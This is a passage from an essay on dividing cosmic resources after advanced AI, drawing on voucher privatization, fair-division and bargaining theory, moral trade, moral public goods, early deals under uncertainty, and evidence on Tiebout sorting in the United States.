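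The point about lifespans matters most to people whose desire for more life never fades, since someone who would be content with a billion years loses nothing by selling the rest. It is also unclear how many people would sell. The commenter on the tickets doubts that there is enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority. If the world's households spent all $500 trillion they own on half of the reachable galaxies, they could offer only $50,000 per galaxy. In *AI 2040*, the government pays every American a dividend that reaches $1.6 million a year by 2035. The comparison is rough because fortunes would also have grown enormously by then, but people who are already comfortable are under much less pressure to sell.

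The critic gives the example of Russia, where the government began giving every citizen a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles in October 1992. People could sell the voucher, put it into an investment fund or exchange it for shares in state companies. The critic says that ordinary Russians mostly sold cheaply and that control passed to a few people within a decade.

Research on Russia confirms the low prices and the concentration of ownership, but suggests that low prices were not the only cause of the concentration. In *Privatizing Russia* (1995), Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, economists who worked on the programme, calculated that voucher auction prices valued all of Russian industry at less than $12 billion. Guriev and Rachinsky, in *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (2005), found that 22 business groups accounted for about two-fifths of sales in the industries they studied.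 But the rules let workers and managers in most firms acquire a 51% stake on favourable terms, so insiders often gained control whatever ordinary citizens did with their vouchers. In 1995 and 1996 the government also transferred large stakes in oil and metals companies to well-connected bidders through rigged auctions, although Treisman argues in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited* (2010) that these auctions created fewer of the great fortunes than people suppose. Russia shows that widely distributed claims can end up in few hands, but it is weaker evidence that a ban on selling vouchers would have prevented this.

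The critic proposes banning people from selling their shares of space, pledging them as collateral or leasing them for a thousand years. American law already prevents people from selling their organs or signing away their Social Security benefits, and no country enforces contracts in which people sell themselves into slavery.

Banning people from selling their shares is not much use if they can hand over control in some other way. Czechoslovakia did not let its citizens sell their privatization vouchers, but in the first round they entrusted more than 70% of their voucher points to investment funds, and some fund managers stripped assets from the companies they came to control.

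The United States had more success in Alaska. In 1971 Congress settled Native land claims by creating corporations owned by Alaska Natives, and barred shareholders from selling their shares for 20 years. Before the ban expired, Congress extended it indefinitely but let each corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. The shares have largely stayed in Native families. Twenty years was too short for people to feel safe about resale, which is a reason to doubt that a waiting period alone would satisfy the critic.

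The critic's other remedy is to release resources slowly. People would divide everything within 1,000 light years now, then use some future contest or civic process to allocate each further shell of the same thickness. The second shell has seven times the volume of the first region and the third has nineteen times, so this would leave nearly everything for later generations to allocate. *AI 2040*'s stages would commit a tenth at once. At Ord's rate of three galaxies a year, waiting a thousand years would put only about 3,000 of 20 billion galaxies out of reach.

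Releasing resources in stages lets people correct mistakes between rounds, which distributing them all at once does not. But the winners of early rounds could use their gains to win later ones, for example by making themselves more intelligent. The critic accepts that later rounds would need some adjustment for this.

Supporters of free sale can point out that these restrictions would stop the people they are meant to protect from trading a remote galaxy for something they want more. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) examines whether the classic arguments for markets and democracy would still apply in the far future, and concludes that future conditions more often strengthen these arguments or leave them unchanged than weaken them.

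Another common argument for free sale is that resources should go to whoever can use them best. This argument works well for farms, because someone who bids more for a field often expects to grow more on it. But a higher bid for a galaxy may only mean that the bidder is richer, and Ruth and Daniel would not agree on what good use is. Renting shares for limited periods, as in the story about sunlight, would capture some of the gains from sale while letting owners change their minds.

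### Who counts as a person

A rule of equal shares must specify who gets one. Under the Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act, people received shares only if they were alive on December 18, 1971. Those born later had to inherit shares or hope that existing owners would vote to issue more, which dilutes the owners' holdings. Only some of the corporations have issued more. Dividing outer space this way would leave out far more people born later, and most of them would have no vote.

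Keeping a reserve for newcomers solves this problem but introduces another, because people could create newcomers to gain a larger share. Suppose N people divide a reserve equally, and one of them makes k copies of themselves, each entitled to a share. The person and their copies then receive (k + 1)/(N + k) of the total. With ten billion people and ten billion copies, the copies alone receive half. Digital minds could make this kind of copying fast and cheap, but people could also increase their group's share slowly by having many children and raising them to hold the same views.

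The critic of *AI 2040* suggests treating all the clones of a person as one person with a single share. This works while the clones remain alike. But after a few centuries living apart, they would have different memories, friends and perhaps values, and it would be hard to justify giving each of a thousand clones a thousandth of a share. People could also make near-copies with just enough changes to count as someone new. Another rule would require anyone who creates a mind to endow it from their own holdings. This removes the profit from copying, but it makes a new mind's wealth depend entirely on who created it.

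AI systems might have claims of their own. *AI 2040* proposes deals that would reward misaligned AIs for cooperating, and a reader asked why well-behaved ones should get nothing. Someone who is apparently one of the authors replied that the team would want to reward aligned AIs too, partly because there will be many cases between aligned and misaligned, and that how to do it needs more research. It is even easier to create more AI systems than more people, so giving each system an equal share would put most of the universe under the control of whoever runs the most copies.

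### Income and control

People can receive income from a resource without having any say in how others use it. This matters for proposals to share the wealth from AI, which range from cash payments to outright ownership.

*AI 2040*'s dividend gives people cash rather than ownership. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe how it would work in an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. Countries agree to limit their economic growth to one doubling a year, and enforce the limit by selling tradable permits for computing power. The proceeds fund payments that start at $25,000 per person in 2033 and rise with the production of computing power. Recipients own none of the machines, so they depend on the government to keep paying. By 2036, only 8% of Americans still have jobs, so few people could threaten to strike if it stopped.

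A share of computing power gives people somewhat more control. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested in 2024 that everyone might get a slice of a future model's computing power, which they could use, resell or donate to a cause such as cancer research. They would decide how their slice is used, but someone else would still own the data centre and could change the terms. People would have a stronger position if they owned part of the data centre and could vote on how to run it, although a small shareholder can easily be outvoted every time.

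At the far end of the range is control of a whole territory, and dividing resources by values requires something close to that. With $1.6 million a year, Daniel could live very well, but he could not keep even one star wild unless its owner agreed. Even full ownership protects a territory only to the extent that other people respect it, and the discussion of *On owning galaxies* treats the survival of property rights after advanced AI as one possibility among several.

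## Trade, bargaining and goods that everyone values

Whatever rule sets the initial shares, the people who hold them can often do better by trading. How much they gain depends on what they want, and people who share some values may gain far more by pooling their shares than by using them separately.

### When is a division fair?

Economists commonly apply two tests to a division. It is proportional if each of n people gets at least 1/n of the total value, as that person measures it. It is envy-free if nobody prefers someone else's share to their own. With three or more people, a division can be proportional without being envy-free. For example, if one of three people values their own share at 40% of the total and the other two shares at 50% and 10%, they have a proportional share but still envy the person whose share they value at 50%.

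A division can pass both tests even though another division would suit everyone better. Bargaining theory therefore asks which agreement people should choose, given what each would get without one. In the earlier example of two blocs on the brink of war, each got its no-deal outcome plus half of what the deal saved. This is a special case of Nash's general solution, which picks the agreement that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains:

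(a − a₀) × (b − b₀)

Here a and b are what the agreement is worth to each party, and a₀ and b₀ are what each would get without it. Multiplying the gains penalizes lopsided agreements, since gains of 5 and 5 give 25, while gains of 9 and 1 give 9.

The Nash bargaining solution is the only one that meets all four conditions listed in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The agreement must be Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Parties in identical positions must gain equally. Changing the units in which one party measures value must not change the outcome, so nobody can get more by claiming to care a million times as much as everyone else. Removing options that the parties would not have chosen must not change their choice.

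Critics have objected to the last condition since the 1950s, as *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) notes. If the lost options include all the ones that were best for one party, that party can now hope for less, which might seem a reason to give it less. Nash's solution still gives it the same amount. The main alternative, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. However, models of actual haggling give Nash's solution some support. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) cites several that lead to it when the parties are in a hurry or the talks might collapse at any step.

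People can also maximize the product of the values they place on their shares when they divide things they cannot cut up, such as whole galaxies. If each person values a share at the sum of the values of its items, this rule, with suitable tie-breaking, ensures that anyone who envies another person's share would stop if one particular item were removed from it. *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (2026) studies this rule.

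### Trading far for near

Suppose that 1% of resources are near Earth and 99% are far away. Ruth values all resources equally by quantity, while Amir cares only about the near ones. Score each person from 0 (nothing they want) to 1 (everything they want). If they split each kind equally, both score 0.5. This division is proportional and envy-free, but Amir's half of the far resources is worthless to him. If he swaps it for Ruth's half of the near resources, he scores 1 and she scores 0.99. Neither envies the other, and the product of their gains over the equal split is 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.245. This is the Nash solution because no other division gives a higher product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is nearly the same, but gives Amir 99.5% of the near resources instead of all of them.

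Now suppose that Amir's preferences become linear in all resources, like Ruth's. The same swap would lower his score from 0.5 to 0.01. No other swap could benefit them both, because each person's score is now the fraction of the total they hold. The two scores always add up to 1, so one person can gain only if the other loses.

Linear preferences alone do not prevent trade. In the original example, twice the near resources were already worth twice as much to Amir. The swap worked because he and Ruth disagreed about the relative value of near and far resources. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) describes one faction that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and another that wants to run simulations of happy lives. Both have linear preferences, but the paperclip makers need planets rich in iron and carbon while the other faction needs starlight, so they can exchange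 planets for stars. The gains would shrink if technology let both factions make what they need from any kind of matter.

*Stratified Utopia*, an essay from October 2025, applies the idea to the whole cosmic endowment. It distinguishes mundane values, which a modest amount of ordinary matter near home can satisfy, from exotic values, which are better satisfied the more resources they get, wherever and whenever those resources are used. In the essay's scenario, mundane values get Earth and its surroundings, and exotic values get the rest, forming a series of shells. In the innermost shell, people still drive to school and go to parties, but there is no extreme poverty or factory farming. Further out, people live for centuries or exist only in simulations, and the outermost shell may contain nothing that anyone today would recognize as a mind.

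The essay argues that markets and negotiations would both tend to produce this pattern, because each side gives up what it values less. It argues that even war would tend to do so, assuming each side would fight hardest for the resources it most wants. A commenter thinks the winner of a war would be much more likely to take everything.

*Stratified Utopia* puts the chance of such a future at about 5%, by multiplying rough guesses for four conditions: resources go to whoever values them most (75%), mundane and exotic values have comparable influence (50%), people with these values still want different resources when the division happens (45%), and the arrangement lasts (30%). The third condition matters most for a division based on idealized values, because reflection might turn people like Amir into people like Ruth. Some attachments would probably survive, since a Hindu who reveres the Ganges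 is unlikely to accept a copy of it in another galaxy. But someone who wants to be richer than their neighbours may never have enough, and people who tell an AI to make them as much money as possible could end up competing for distant galaxies that they never cared about.

Trading distant resources for nearby ones also doesn't help people who want the same nearby place for incompatible purposes. In the discussion of the essay, its author gives the example of the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, where some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Jewish temple, and others would mourn if anyone demolished the Al-Aqsa Mosque to make way for it. It is not obvious that any number of distant galaxies would make up for either loss.

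### Trading across moral views

People can also trade actions. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In its main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to the same cause if Paul stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they consider much more important.

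Moral trade is possible even between direct opponents. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights campaign and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control campaign. If the two donations would cancel out, both should prefer to send the $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support. In 2012 a website called Repledge tried to arrange such swaps between Republican and Democratic donors, but it closed before making any, apparently because of doubts about campaign finance law.

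Daniel could likewise pay Ruth to leave some of her stars alone. But he would face what Ord calls a problem of counterfactual trust, because he would need to know that she would otherwise have used those particular stars. Contracts cannot easily settle this, and even Ruth might not know. The prospect of payment would also encourage people to threaten to use wild stars they had no interest in. Ord doubts that such incentives would make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers if they thought the offers were backfiring. But if Daniel stopped for that reason, he would still have no trade.

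Offering people money to compromise on a value they hold sacred tends to make them less willing to do so, but they may agree if the other side gives up something sacred too. Tomasik cites research on this by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others.

Holders can also change what they do with their territories so that each territory serves both sets of values. Tomasik imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end suffering in the wild even if most habitats disappear. If each side has an even chance of taking full control, and full control is worth 100 to it, fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. They could instead agree to remove the 60% of suffering animals that matter least to the ecologists, mostly insects, while keeping every species and the large animals. Tomasik supposes each side would value this at about 60.

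Forethought uses the term "hybrid good" for something that satisfies two sets of values at once, such as the society of blissful and wise people described earlier. But in Forethought's essay on convergence, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that hybrid goods would help much when both sides have linear preferences and do not discount the future. The structure that produces the most bliss from a given amount of energy is probably very specific, and so is the structure that produces the most wisdom. A structure that did both would probably be much worse at each, so each side would do about as well by building its own.

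Similar values can be especially hard to combine. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe two people who care above all about worship but believe in different gods, and a third who cares mostly about the environment. Either worshipper could probably gain more by trading with the environmentalist than with the other worshipper, because nobody can devote the same act of worship to both gods.

Even a perfect hybrid good has limited benefits when preferences are linear. If two people each own a galaxy and find a use for both galaxies that is ideal by each person's values, each gets two galaxies' worth of value instead of one. To gain a hundredfold, they would need 98 more partners and a single use of resources that was nearly ideal for 100 different sets of values.

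Some people would reject an even split. Tomasik considers someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. For this person, a brain made from all the available matter M would be worth M², and one made from half of it would be worth M²/4. An even chance of getting everything is worth M²/2 on average, so this person would rather gamble than share. Tomasik thinks such preferences are rare.

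### The case against full separation

If people share even a weak concern for something, they could lose far more by keeping their territories fully separate than they would gain from these trades. In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026), Tom Davidson, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor imagine a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each owner can fill their galaxy with a private good, such as simulations of themselves, or with a shared good that everyone values, such as flourishing civilizations. Each values the private good 1,000 times as much as the shared one and doesn't value other people's private goods at all. All these preferences are linear.

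One galaxy of the shared good counts as 1 unit of value. If everyone chooses the private good, each owner gets 1,000 units. If everyone switches to the shared good, each owner gets a million units, because they value it in every galaxy, whoever owns it. Everyone is then a thousand times better off by their own standards, without anyone having become less selfish.

The shared good in this example is a moral public good, something many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. The economist Milton Friedman likewise wrote in 1962 that relieving poverty benefited him equally whether he or someone else paid for it, so each person might be willing to contribute if everyone else did.

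Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, later named the idea *moral public goods* in a blog post. He describes a kingdom with a million peasants and a thousand nobles, where each noble is as rich as 10,000 peasants. A dollar does a peasant 10,000 times as much good as it does a noble, but a noble cares only a millionth as much about any one peasant as about themselves. Giving away a dollar is therefore worth only a hundredth as much to a noble as keeping it. If all the nobles are taxed, each dollar that a noble pays comes with 999 from the others. To that noble, the resulting $1,000 for the peasants is worth ten times the dollar they lose. So every noble may vote for a tax while giving nothing to charity.

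The galaxy owners are in a similar position. If one of them keeps the private good while everyone else switches, that person gets 999,999 units from the others' galaxies and 1,000 from their own, for a total of 1,000,999. This is slightly more than the million they would get by switching too. Every owner has the same reason to free-ride, so all of them may end up back at 1,000. They cannot exclude free-riders, because anyone who wants the shared good to exist is satisfied once it does.

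Forethought concludes that power should be widely distributed, but under governments that can tax people to pay for goods they vote for. This counts against any partition in which millions of independent territories owe nothing to a common fund. But a tax also takes money from people who do not value what it pays for. Forethought mentions that people might coordinate to keep large parts of space as nature preserves, a use it counts as having no value. If a tax funded these preserves, Daniel would welcome this, but Ruth would have to help pay for something she considers a waste.

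A voluntary contract would avoid this problem, since people could sign up only for goods they care about. In an assurance contract, people promise to contribute if enough others do. A single refusal cancels the contract if everyone must sign, but if only 90% must, each person can hope that the others will reach the threshold without them.

Forethought calculates how often such contracts would succeed in a simple model where everyone decides at once. With 1,000 people who value a dollar of spending on the shared good at 1% of a dollar spent on themselves, each has about an 89.5% chance of signing, and the contract gets the required 90% of people to sign only about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value the shared good at 0.001%, the contract almost never succeeds, although success would give each person $900 worth of benefit for every dollar they paid. If the same 100 million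 people valued the shared good more, at 0.1%, the contract would succeed 99% of the time.

Repeated contracts might work better, because people could see who had contributed before, but Forethought has studied these less. Forethought also raises the problem that someone able to edit their own values could stop caring about the shared good if they expected to be asked to pay for it. The organizers would then leave that person out of the deal and the others would still pay, but if everyone did this, nobody would pay for the good.

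The thousandfold gain requires the number of owners to be much larger than the ratio between the two values. A million owners would lose by switching if each valued the private good ten million times as much as the shared one. Forethought considers ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible and ratios in the billions somewhat plausible, but nobody has measured what people would want after long reflection.

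The result also fails for people who spend a fixed fraction of their resources on moral causes, whatever a contribution achieves. Coordination lets each contribution produce more of the shared good, but these people do not contribute more in response. Similarly, donors today rarely give much more when they learn that a charity is far more effective than they thought.

In other cases, distributing resources widely reduces spending on the shared good. Suppose everyone wants one unit of resources for themselves before they will spend anything on others, and coordination does not change this. A dictator with B units keeps one and spends B − 1 on the shared good. If N people share the B units instead, they keep N and spend B − N.

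People may also prefer to cooperate with a smaller group. Forethought describes a nationalist who values a good for their own nation 100 times as much as one that all of humanity shares. If the nation has a billion nationalists and the world has ten billion people, the nationalist does ten times better by cooperating with the other nationalists than with everyone. People might also pool their resources for a bad aim, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively.

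### Deals made under uncertainty

Some gains from trade exist only while people do not know what will happen. For example, you can insure your house against fire only before it burns. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this idea to the period before a possible intelligence explosion (AI systems rapidly accelerating further progress in AI).

Suppose the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser only 1. If each country values every tenfold increase in resources equally, each would value this gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much prefer a deal that gives each of them 5,000. A country with linear preferences like Ruth's would gain nothing from the deal.

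The benefit of a deal shrinks as it becomes clearer who would win. Forethought measures this benefit as what remains of the 10,000 units after each side has received just enough to prefer a deal to the gamble. At even odds, 9,800 units remain. If one side has a 90% chance of winning, about 6,000 remain, and at 99% fewer than 900 do. Nobody can predict which way the odds will move, but a move away from even odds reduces the benefit more than an equal move towards them increases it, so waiting makes the deal less valuable on average, even when one side is already ahead. The weaker side has more reason to hurry, and it can offer the stronger side a larger share in return for settling early.

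Individuals could insure each other against uncertainty about how much there will be to own. Suppose Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if people can buy resources in space and 10 if they cannot, with both outcomes equally likely. Annie values each additional unit equally, while Bob mostly wants to avoid being poor. They agree that he will give her 30 units in the rich outcome and she will give him 8 in the poor one. Annie's average rises from 55 to 66. Bob's average falls, but he prefers an equal chance of 70 or 18 to an equal chance of 100 or 10.

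People could also make deals about moral questions. Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain moral theory is correct, in which case each unit of resources could do 100 times as much good. Ben does not care whether the theory is correct. He could promise her all his resources if it proves correct, in return for a small payment if it does not. Ava would nearly double the good she expects to do, and Ben would expect a slight gain. They would need an arbiter whose verdict both accept, and Forethought suggests that a future AI system could do this job.

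These deals have serious dangers. The case for dividing resources by values rests on what people would want after long reflection, but early deals bind them to what they want before it. Someone might sell a claim to a galaxy because they cannot imagine needing it, then find many uses for it a century later. If people can no longer earn much by working, the seller may never be able to buy it back. Wealthy and well-connected people are also likely to understand the value of such claims sooner than everyone else, as some did with Russia's privatization vouchers.

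Forethought defends early deals partly by arguing that they improve the prospects of everyone involved and hurt nobody else. That is doubtful for a deal between two great powers. If the United States and China divide all future resources between themselves, other countries may get nothing. Such a deal would also need a new means of enforcement, because a country that became sure of winning would have a strong incentive to break it.

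A deal could cover only the first 20 years, with new negotiations to follow. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would prove. But a side that has become much stronger by the time of the review can demand better terms, so both sides may race to gain strength before then.

For individuals, Forethought suggests testing whether people understand what they sign, letting courts cancel deals that were clearly unwise when made, and limiting how much anyone may stake, and it mentions a cap of 10% of a person's eventual claim. The cap would keep people from losing everything through one foolish decision, but it would also prevent Bob's insurance deal, in which he gives up 30% of his holdings in the rich outcome.

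## How people sort themselves into communities

Galaxy owners can swap resources or sign contracts without living near each other. But everyone in a community shares its laws, schools and parks, so people who want different ones have to live somewhere else. Partition schemes therefore rely on sorting, the movement of people into communities that suit their values or tastes.

### Tiebout's model

Economists took up sorting as a way around a problem with taxes. If a government taxes people according to how much they say they want a public good, they can free-ride by saying that they want very little. By the mid-1950s, Richard Musgrave and Paul Samuelson had concluded that no market could determine how much to spend on public goods. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, replied that local government is an exception. People choosing among suburbs compare their schools, beaches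 and police, and the taxes that pay for them. A family that moves to a town with excellent schools and high taxes reveals that it wants the schools and starts paying for them.

The model makes seven assumptions. People move to whichever community suits them best, they know what each one offers, and they have many to choose from. They live on dividends, so they don't need to be near a job. Nothing one community does affects another. Each community has an ideal size, at which its services cost least per resident, because something such as land is in fixed supply. Finally, communities below their ideal size try to attract people, and those above it try to lose them.

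Under these conditions, people who want the same services end up living in the same town. A town government can offer a fixed set of services without finding out what its residents want, and the towns that attract enough people survive, much as in Nozick's filter. The more communities there are and the more they vary, the closer each person gets to their ideal.

The ideal size keeps the number of communities finite. In Tiebout's example, a town of 13,000 needs a 500-yard beach to give residents the space they want. If the beach is only 600 yards long, the town cannot double in size, and latecomers must find a similar town or accept something worse. Without such a limit, each person could become their own municipal government. Tiebout dismissed this as unrealistic, but it closely resembles Yampolskiy's proposal to give everyone a simulated universe.

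Tiebout also admitted that the other assumptions are only roughly true. If lifeguards win higher wages, taxes will rise in every town with a beach, and residents who never swim must decide whether the extra tax is worth the cost of moving. If one town neglects its police or its diseased elm trees, it can harm the next town, and the two may then need a common authority.

### When free movement fails

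Bewley (1981), in *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, set out a rigorous version of the theory in which people settle down and the result is Pareto optimal, but only under assumptions so special that the local public goods become essentially private. Roughly, serving twice as many people has to cost twice as much, so residents save nothing by sharing, and everyone in a town wants the same goods. When Bewley relaxed these assumptions in a series of examples, people sometimes never settled and sometimes settled on an inefficient arrangement. Stiglitz (1982), in *The Theory of Local Public Goods Twenty-Five Years After Tiebout*, likewise found that competition between communities is efficient only under fairly restrictive assumptions.

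In a simple case of the second kind, half the people in each of two villages want to spend nothing on parks and the other half want to spend 10 units each. Each village compromises on 5. If a person's loss is the square of the gap between what they want and what they get, everyone loses 25. They would all lose nothing if the park lovers gathered in one village and everyone else in the other. But nobody gains by moving alone, because the other village is the same, so even a tiny moving cost keeps everyone where they are unless somebody organizes the exchange.

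If people also care who their neighbours are, there may be no arrangement that lasts. Tiebout mentioned in a footnote that people like to live among "nice" neighbours, and thought that having more communities to choose from would help with this too, but it does not always help. Suppose Leila, Marco and Nora can move for free between as many houses as they like. Leila prefers living with Marco to living with Nora, Marco prefers Nora to Leila, and Nora prefers Leila to Marco. Each would rather live with either of the others than alone, but would rather live alone than with both. In each of the five possible arrangements, someone will want to move.

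| Who lives together | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Any two move in together |
| Leila and Marco | Marco leaves to join Nora |
| Marco and Nora | Nora leaves to join Leila |
| Nora and Leila | Leila leaves to join Marco |
| All three | Anyone leaves to live alone |

The person left alone always welcomes the newcomer, so the three could keep moving forever. Nozick never proved that a stable world exists, and this example shows that there may not be one for real people, who cannot create new companions by imagining them.

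The trouble comes from the cycle in their preferences. If all three agreed on who was the best company and who was second best, those two would stay together. A moving cost would also help if it exceeded the gain from a better housemate, although in Tiebout's model moving costs only do harm. Large communities may be less prone to such cycles, since few people choose a city for the sake of one resident. But one group can still follow another from place to place. Wealthy people may like living near artists, move in, and drive up the rents until the artists leave.

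### How many communities?

In Tiebout's model, people move between towns with fixed borders. *On the Number and Size of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore, 1997) models the opposite case, in which the borders change and people stay where they are. Choosing borders then involves a trade-off, because a larger country can spread the cost of its government over more taxpayers but also includes more people who dislike what the government does.

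In the model, the world is a line of length 1 with people spread evenly along it. A person's position represents both where they live and what policy they want, so neighbours want similar policies. Each country has one government in the middle of its territory. The government costs k, however large the country is, and everyone in the country pays an equal share. A government located where you are is worth g to you, and you lose a fraction a of that value for each unit of distance from it.

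If there are N countries of equal size, the governments cost kN in total. The average person is 1/(4N) away from their government, so distance costs people ga/(4N) altogether. The sum of the two costs is smallest when

N* = √(ga/4k)

If people instead settle borders by majority vote, the stable number is

Ñ = √(ga/2k)

Suppose ga/k = 400. The efficient number of countries is then √100 = 10, while voters choose about √200, or 14. In units of k, ten countries cost 20 in total, 10 for government and 10 for distance. Fourteen countries cost about 21.1, only 6% more.

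Voters want too many countries because those who gain most from a split don't count the losses of people near the old government. For example, suppose one country, with its government at the midpoint of the line, splits into two, with governments a quarter of the way from each end. Half the voters live in the two outer quarters, and each of them is now 0.25 closer to their government. People in the middle half gain less, and those who lived beside the old government are now as much as 0.25 farther away, so the average gain across the whole population is only 0.125.

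This result depends on each extra unit of distance causing the same loss. In a review of the pair's later book for the Independent Institute, the economist David Friedman pointed out that the result can reverse if the loss grows faster than distance. In the example of one country splitting, if the loss were proportional to the square of distance, the deciding voter's gain would equal the average gain, so the vote would be efficient. If the loss grew even faster, voters would reject some splits that were worth making.

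The result also depends on people being spread evenly. Radax (2009), in *The Number and Size of Nations Revisited*, recalculated the model for populations that cluster in various ways and found that the standard result usually does not hold. Radax also notes that the model cannot represent isolated minorities, because it assumes that neighbors always want nearly the same thing. Ruth and Daniel could easily live on the same street, in which case no border would give each of them a suitable government.

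A simpler example from Spolaore (2012), *The Economics of Political Borders*, shows how voters can break up a union that is worth keeping. Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that North, Centre and South have equal populations, and that uniting saves each resident $60 in taxes. The union adopts the Centre's policies, which northerners and southerners dislike as much as losing $75. They make up two-thirds of the voters and vote to leave. Yet for every three people, one from each region, the union saves $180 and causes $150 worth of dissatisfaction. If each person in the Centre paid $50, and each person in the North and South received $25, everyone would be $10 better off in the union than outside it.

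Spolaore finds that governments rarely make such payments. They cannot easily measure how much people dislike a policy, and people have an incentive to exaggerate. Some of the money might go from poor regions to rich ones. The Centre could also stop paying once the others had joined, because taxes are easier to change than borders. An outside guarantee can help with this last problem. In 1971, Italy and Austria signed a treaty that gave the mostly German-speaking province of Bolzano more autonomy within Italy and sent disputes to the International Court of Justice.

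The best size for a community also depends on trade and war. Open trade makes small countries more viable because their firms can sell abroad. War favors large countries because they can defend themselves at a lower cost per person. Alesina and Spolaore (1996), in *International Conflict, Defense Spending and the Size of Countries*, account for war by subtracting the expected stakes of conflict from the cost of distance (ga in the formula above). If the stakes are half as large as ga, voters in the earlier example choose 10 countries instead of 14. A central authority that kept the peace and protected trade, like Alexander's UniGov, would therefore encourage people to form smaller communities. But in the model, making each dispute less likely to turn violent can increase the total number of violent disputes, because countries break up, which creates more borders.

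### Do people move to live by their values?

Americans can move freely between thousands of towns with different taxes and schools, so the United States is a natural place to test Tiebout's model. In *Assessing the Importance of Tiebout Sorting*, Rhode and Strumpf (2001) use the model to predict that if people choose communities mainly for their policies, communities should become more different, or at least no more alike, as moving gets cheaper. Moving and travelling became far cheaper between the mid-nineteenth century and 1990.

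They looked at a national sample of municipalities, all 92 municipalities in the Boston area, and every county outside Alaska, in some cases going back to 1850. Almost every measure showed places becoming more alike, not more different. The spread in county education spending per person, as a fraction of the average, fell from 0.66 in 1890 to 0.25 in 1992. The spread in school taxes between municipalities fell by two-thirds. They measured how far groups live apart with an index that is 0 when every place has the same mix and 1 when the groups never share a place. Between counties, the index for presidential votes fell from 0.27 in 1892 to 0.17 in 1988. Between municipalities, the index for Black residents fell from 0.72 in 1870 to 0.57 in 1990.

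Some of the convergence in school spending probably came from state governments, which took over much of the cost of schools during the twentieth century, but that would not explain why the populations also became more alike. A simpler explanation is that few households move mainly for public services. In a national housing survey of more than 50,000 homes, only 5% of households that had moved in the past year gave public services, including schools, as their main reason, while about half named a job or family and friends. Rhode and Strumpf conclude that other motives have outweighed policies, not that policies are irrelevant.

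In the Boston area, one could easily mistake sorting by race for sorting by values. Race was the only characteristic on which the area's municipalities clearly became more different from one another. All of that increase was between the city and its suburbs, and Rhode and Strumpf attribute it mostly to discrimination. Nationally, they find that about half of the racial separation between neighbourhoods is within municipalities, where people receive much the same public services. Over four-fifths of the variation in family income is also within municipalities. Differences in local government can't explain why people choose one neighbourhood over another in the same municipality.

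Bayer and McMillan (2012), in *Tiebout Sorting and Neighborhood Stratification*, use simulations to separate some of these motives. When they reduced commuting costs, households became markedly more segregated by race and education, and somewhat more by income, because more of them could live near people like themselves. When they removed housing preferences, segregation by income fell but segregation by race rose. Differences in housing therefore separate rich from poor even when nobody is trying to live among their own class, and bring together some people of different races who want the same kind of house.

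Party membership is a better indicator of values than income is, and Democrats and Republicans do live largely apart. Brown and Enos's *Partisan Segregation Project* calculates the political make-up of each registered voter's 1,000 nearest neighbours, giving more weight to the closest. The Harvard Gazette's *Democrats and Republicans live in partisan bubbles, study finds* (2021) reports that the typical Democrat has almost no contact with Republican neighbours. But data on where people live do not show why they live there, so a Democrat who moved to Chicago for a job looks the same as one who moved there to get away from Republicans.

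In *Sources and Extent of Rising Partisan Segregation in the U.S.*, Brown, Cantoni and colleagues (2025) followed 143 million voters in the states that record party membership from 2008 to 2020. Partisan segregation rose at every scale they examined. The spread in Democratic share across counties grew by 7.7%, and the proportion of Americans living in highly segregated counties grew by 28.3%.

Places became more politically uniform mostly because of how their residents registered, and moving accounted for little of the change. In counties that became more Democratic, people moving in and out explained 12.0% of the change, while the largest part, 46.9%, came from young voters replacing those who had died. In counties that became more Republican, moving explained 14.1%, and existing voters who switched between the two main parties explained 39.6%.

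Martin and Webster (2020), in *Does Residential Sorting Explain Geographic Polarization?*, reached a similar conclusion from voter registration records. Democrats and Republicans who moved did choose different places, but they seemed to be looking for things that correlate with party, such as population density. In a simulation, this difference would have had to be about five times larger to maintain the political divide between places. Martin and Webster concluded that where people live must influence their politics.

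Some people move because of policy. In *Are People Fleeing States with Abortion Bans?*, Dench and colleagues (2025) used postal data to compare states that banned abortion after the Supreme Court allowed it in 2022 with states that protected access. They estimated that about a year later, states with total bans were losing more than 36,000 residents a quarter because of the bans. The effect was larger for people living alone than for families. This is good evidence that an important moral disagreement can affect where people live, although the quarterly loss was less than 0.1% of those states' residents.

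### What federalism can show about partition

These findings make it doubtful that people would divide themselves neatly by values if borders were open. But American states share a constitution, a national economy and, for the most part, a language, so moving between them changes much less than moving to a territory built around a different idea of the good life. People might sort more if communities differed more, or if they did not need jobs, though friends and family would still discourage them from moving. Tiebout's assumption that everyone lives on dividends has never been true of the United States, but it would be nearly true in the world of *AI 2040*, where few people work and the government pays everyone a large income.

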